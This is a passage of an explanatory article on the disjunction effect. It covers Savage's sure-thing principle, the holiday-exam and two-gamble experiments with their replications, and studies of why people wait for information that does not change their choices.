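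One group imagined that they had just passed a hard exam, and another that they had failed it and would have to retake it. The third group would not learn their result until after the original offer ended, but if they paid the $5 they could learn it before deciding.

| Exam result | Buy | Decline | Pay $5 to decide later |
|---|---|---|---|
| passed | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| failed | 57% | 12% | 31% |
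| not yet known | 32% | 7% | 61% |

Most students who knew their exam result bought the holiday, whether the result was good or bad. Only 32% of those who didn't know their result bought it. *Classical Logical versus Quantum Conceptual Thought* (2008) calls this drop a crucial demonstration of what Tversky and Shafir named the disjunction effect.

### The sure-thing principle

The students' choices seem to conflict with a rule that Savage illustrated in 1954 with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property. He considers the next presidential election relevant, so he asks whether he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and decides he would. He would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win, so he buys without waiting for the election.

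Savage's sure-thing principle says that if a person prefers one act to another knowing that an event has happened, and also prefers it knowing that the event has not happened, they should prefer it when they don't know. This follows for someone who maximises expected utility, because an act that is better in both cases is also better on average, as long as the two cases have the same probabilities under either act. Learning which case holds is then worth nothing.

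The sure-thing principle can fail when the action changes the probabilities of the outcomes. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, discusses a counterexample by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which the election is for mayor and buying the property would help the Democrat win. Suppose that a Democratic win costs the businessman 100, that buying gains him 10 whoever wins, and that buying raises the Democrat's chance from 0.3 to 0.6. His expected payoff is 10 − 0.6 × 100 = −50 if he buys and −0.3 × 100 = −30 if he doesn't. He should therefore not buy before the election, although he would gain by buying after it, whoever had won.

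Jeffrey proposed limiting the sure-thing principle to cases where the event is independent of the act. Pearl argues that this excludes too many cases, and that the principle fails only when the act causes the event to become more or less likely. On Pearl's version, as in causal decision theory, a person facing Newcomb's problem should take both boxes.

The holiday problem meets the condition, since the students had already taken the exam. A student who would buy after either result should buy at once, because paying to wait would leave them with the same holiday and $5 less.

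### What the percentages can prove

The principle is about one person's preferences, but each student answered only one version of the holiday problem. Suppose half of them would want the holiday only as a reward for passing, and the other half only as a consolation for failing. Then 50% would buy after either result and nobody would buy before learning the result, yet everyone would be following the principle and would have a good reason to pay $5 to wait for the result.

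Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2025), in *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability*, use a population like this one to show that a drop in the overall percentage proves nothing by itself. They also derive what the percentages can prove. Let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of people who would act in each of the two known cases, and x the share who would act without knowing. If everyone follows the principle, then

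x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≤ x ≤ x₁ + x₂

For the holiday, the lower limit is 0.54 + 0.57 − 1 = 0.11, and the observed share was 0.32, so the percentages are consistent with the principle. But this requires many students to have preferences that depend on the result. At most 32% could be willing to buy in both cases, so at least 22% would buy only after passing and at least 25% only after failing.

Some psychologists have treated the drop as a violation of the law of total probability, which has encouraged them to model thinking with the mathematics of quantum theory. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens reply that the law relates probabilities within a single situation, and that telling people a result creates a different one, in which they may reasonably choose differently.

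### Two gambles and the replications

Tversky and Shafir's second experiment did follow individuals. *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles*, by Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos, reports that 98 people imagined they had just taken a gamble with an equal chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and were asked whether they would take it again. They answered three versions of the question, at least a week apart. After a win, 69% accepted the second gamble, and after a loss 59% did, but only 36% accepted when they didn't know the first result. With separate groups of 71 people, the figures were 69%, 57% and 38%.

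Forty of the 98 accepted after both a win and a loss, and 26 of these refused when they didn't know the outcome. Four others did the opposite, so 30 people broke the principle. Broekaert and colleagues object that people's answers are partly random, so one set of answers doesn't reveal a settled preference. A calculation supports them. If each person's three answers had been unrelated, with the same overall rates of acceptance, we would expect about 26 people (0.69 × 0.59 × 0.64 × 98) to accept in both known cases and refuse in the unknown one. The count of individuals therefore adds little to the overall percentages.

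The result has also been hard to repeat. Anton Kühberger and colleagues found no significant effect in 2001 with the original stakes, with lower stakes or with real money. The table, worked out from the answer patterns that Broekaert and colleagues collected, looks only at people who accepted the second gamble after both a win and a loss:

| Experiment | Participants | Refused when they didn't know |
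|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Shafir, 1992 | 98 | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Kühberger and colleagues, 2001 | 35 | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| Lambdin and Burdsal, 2007 | 55 | 9 of 21 (43%) |
| Broekaert and colleagues, known results first | 407 | 33 of 184 (18%) |
| Broekaert and colleagues, unknown result first | 415 | 27 of 161 (17%) |

In an online study of 1,119 people, Broekaert and colleagues found a disjunction effect only among the more risk-averse participants, and only when they saw the versions with known results first. When they saw the version with the unknown result first, these participants gambled more when they didn't know the result. Because the effect reversed with the order of the questions, people's earlier answers probably had a large influence on it.

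Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Replication*, repeated both of the 1992 experiments with 890 people recruited online. They measured each effect with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the version of the question makes no difference to the answers and 1 when it determines them completely. For the holiday problem, V was 0.30, compared with 0.22 in the original. For the gambles, V was 0.11, with a confidence interval that included zero, compared with 0.26 in the original. Results were similar whether each person answered one version or all of them. They therefore replicated the tendency to pay to wait for the exam result, but not the gambling effect.

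### Waiting for news and then using it

Bastardi and Shafir (1998), in *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information*, studied what people do after they have waited for information. In one problem, 82% of students registered for an interesting course when they knew that a less popular professor would teach it, and everyone in a separate group registered when they knew that an excellent professor would. So about 82% should register without needing to know which professor it will be.

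When students didn't know which professor would teach the course, only 42% registered at once, and 56% waited a day to find out. Waiting carried no penalty, so it was not a mistake in itself. But after learning that they would get the less popular professor, nearly half of those who had waited decided against the course. In all, 29% turned it down, compared with 18% of those who had known this from the start.

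This design avoids the difficulty with the holiday figures because one result is clearly better than the other. Someone who would take the course with the worse professor would surely take it with the better one.

To look for the cause, Bastardi and Shafir used several versions of a problem about a CD player on sale at half price. The buyer's amplifier has just broken, and the repair will cost either $90 or nothing, depending on the warranty. In all but the last version, the buyer eventually learns that the repair will cost $90.

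| Version | People | Bought the player |
|---|---|---|
| knew about the $90 from the start | 93 | 91% |
| unsure at first, but learned of the $90 before being asked to choose | 161 | 75% |
| unsure, and could wait because the shops were shut | 60 | 77% |
| unsure, and could wait to find out the cost | 109 | 55% |
| unsure, with no chance to find out | 243 | 74% |

The last row is better evidence against the sure-thing principle than the holiday experiment. Anyone who would buy the player while owing $90 would presumably also buy it while owing nothing, so about 91% should have bought it without knowing whether they owed the money.

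The other rows show that mentioning the uncertainty reduced purchases, perhaps because people assumed that the experimenters would mention only what mattered. Waiting to learn the cost reduced purchases further. Waiting for another reason did not, although about 70% of people waited in both versions. People seem to have inferred from their decision to wait for the news that it should matter.

People can respond differently to the same news, depending on what else they thought it might be. Bastardi and Shafir asked people acting as loan officers to consider a mortgage applicant with an unpaid debt of $5,000. Of those who knew the amount from the start, 29% approved the loan. Approval was 72% among people who had waited to learn whether the debt was $5,000 or $25,000, but 29% among those who waited to learn whether it was $5,000 or $1,000.

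Two experiments used real stakes. In the first, 45 students could enter a raffle whose winner would have to buy a cassette player at a reduced price. Of those who knew that the price was $30, 57% entered, compared with 23% of those who had first been unsure whether it would be $10 or $30. This experiment was small, and more than half of the unsure group declined immediately, so waiting explains only part of the difference. In the second experiment, 133 students could accept a proposed split of $10 or reject it, which left both players with nothing. Of those who knew that they had been offered $2, 20% rejected it, compared with 35% of those who could first wait to see whether the offer was $2 or $5.

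The effect also appears among professionals considering a serious but hypothetical choice. According to Princeton University, 65% of dialysis nurses were willing to donate a kidney to a relative if they had first decided to be tested for compatibility, compared with 44% if they knew from the start that they were suitable.

Bastardi and Shafir think people will find it hard to unlearn the habit of waiting for information that should not change their choice. Someone who waits for news and then acts on it sees nothing wrong, because the news did affect the choice. Bastardi and Shafir add that waiting can improve a decision if the person would otherwise have given the information too little weight.

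### Why people wait

Tversky and Shafir argued that people want a definite reason before they act. In a passage quoted in *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014), they suggest that the holiday is a reward for a student who has passed and a consolation for one who has failed. A student who doesn't know the result has neither reason. This fits the holiday well but can't be the whole explanation, because people also held back from buying the CD player, even though the reason to buy it, its low price, is the same whatever the repair costs.

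Another explanation is that people don't work through the cases. Tversky and Shafir reported that people followed the principle once they knew what they would choose after each outcome. Similarly, when Bastardi and Shafir gave 34 people both the simple and uncertain versions of the CD problem, only one bought the player in the first but not the second.

Uncertainty itself seems to make the cases harder to think about. Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa, in *Probabilistic States versus Multiple Certainties*, asked people to name a price for a firm that might have a low or a high value. In another version, people offered one price to two firms, one of each kind. The calculations are the same, but people were much more likely to find the best strategy when both firms certainly existed. Esponda and Vespa (2023), in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, found that people choose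 differently when a problem directs their attention to the cases in which their choice matters, and that this largely explains several well-known errors, including bidding too much in auctions.

People may also simply want to know. Of the 34 people who saw both versions of the CD problem, 56% still chose to wait, although the news changed almost nobody's decision. Bastardi and Shafir also found that 92% waited to learn whether the repair would cost $90 or $180, which could help only people who would buy at $90 but not at $180. If the 70% who waited to learn whether the cost was $0 or $90 had needed to know, they would not have bought at $90, so at most 30% would have had a reason to wait to learn whether it was $90 or $180.

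Because these waits were free, they are weak evidence of how much people value knowing. Studies in which people pay are more informative. In *Paying for Confidence* (2010), Kfir Eliaz and Andrew Schotter found that people about to make a risky choice would pay to learn how likely it was to be right, even though the answer could not change the choice. After further tests, they concluded that people wanted to feel confident in their decision, rather than liking information in general. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2016), Bennett and colleagues removed the decision. Their participants gave up part of their winnings to learn the result of a lottery early, though they could not affect it. The best explanation was that people dislike remaining uncertain for a long time.

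If knowing brings pleasure or relief, a student could reasonably pay $5 to learn an exam result before booking a holiday. The usual calculation of the value of information leaves this benefit out. But curiosity doesn't explain why people who had waited for news then turned down a course or a CD player they would otherwise have chosen. Someone who was only curious would have read the news and still bought the CD player.
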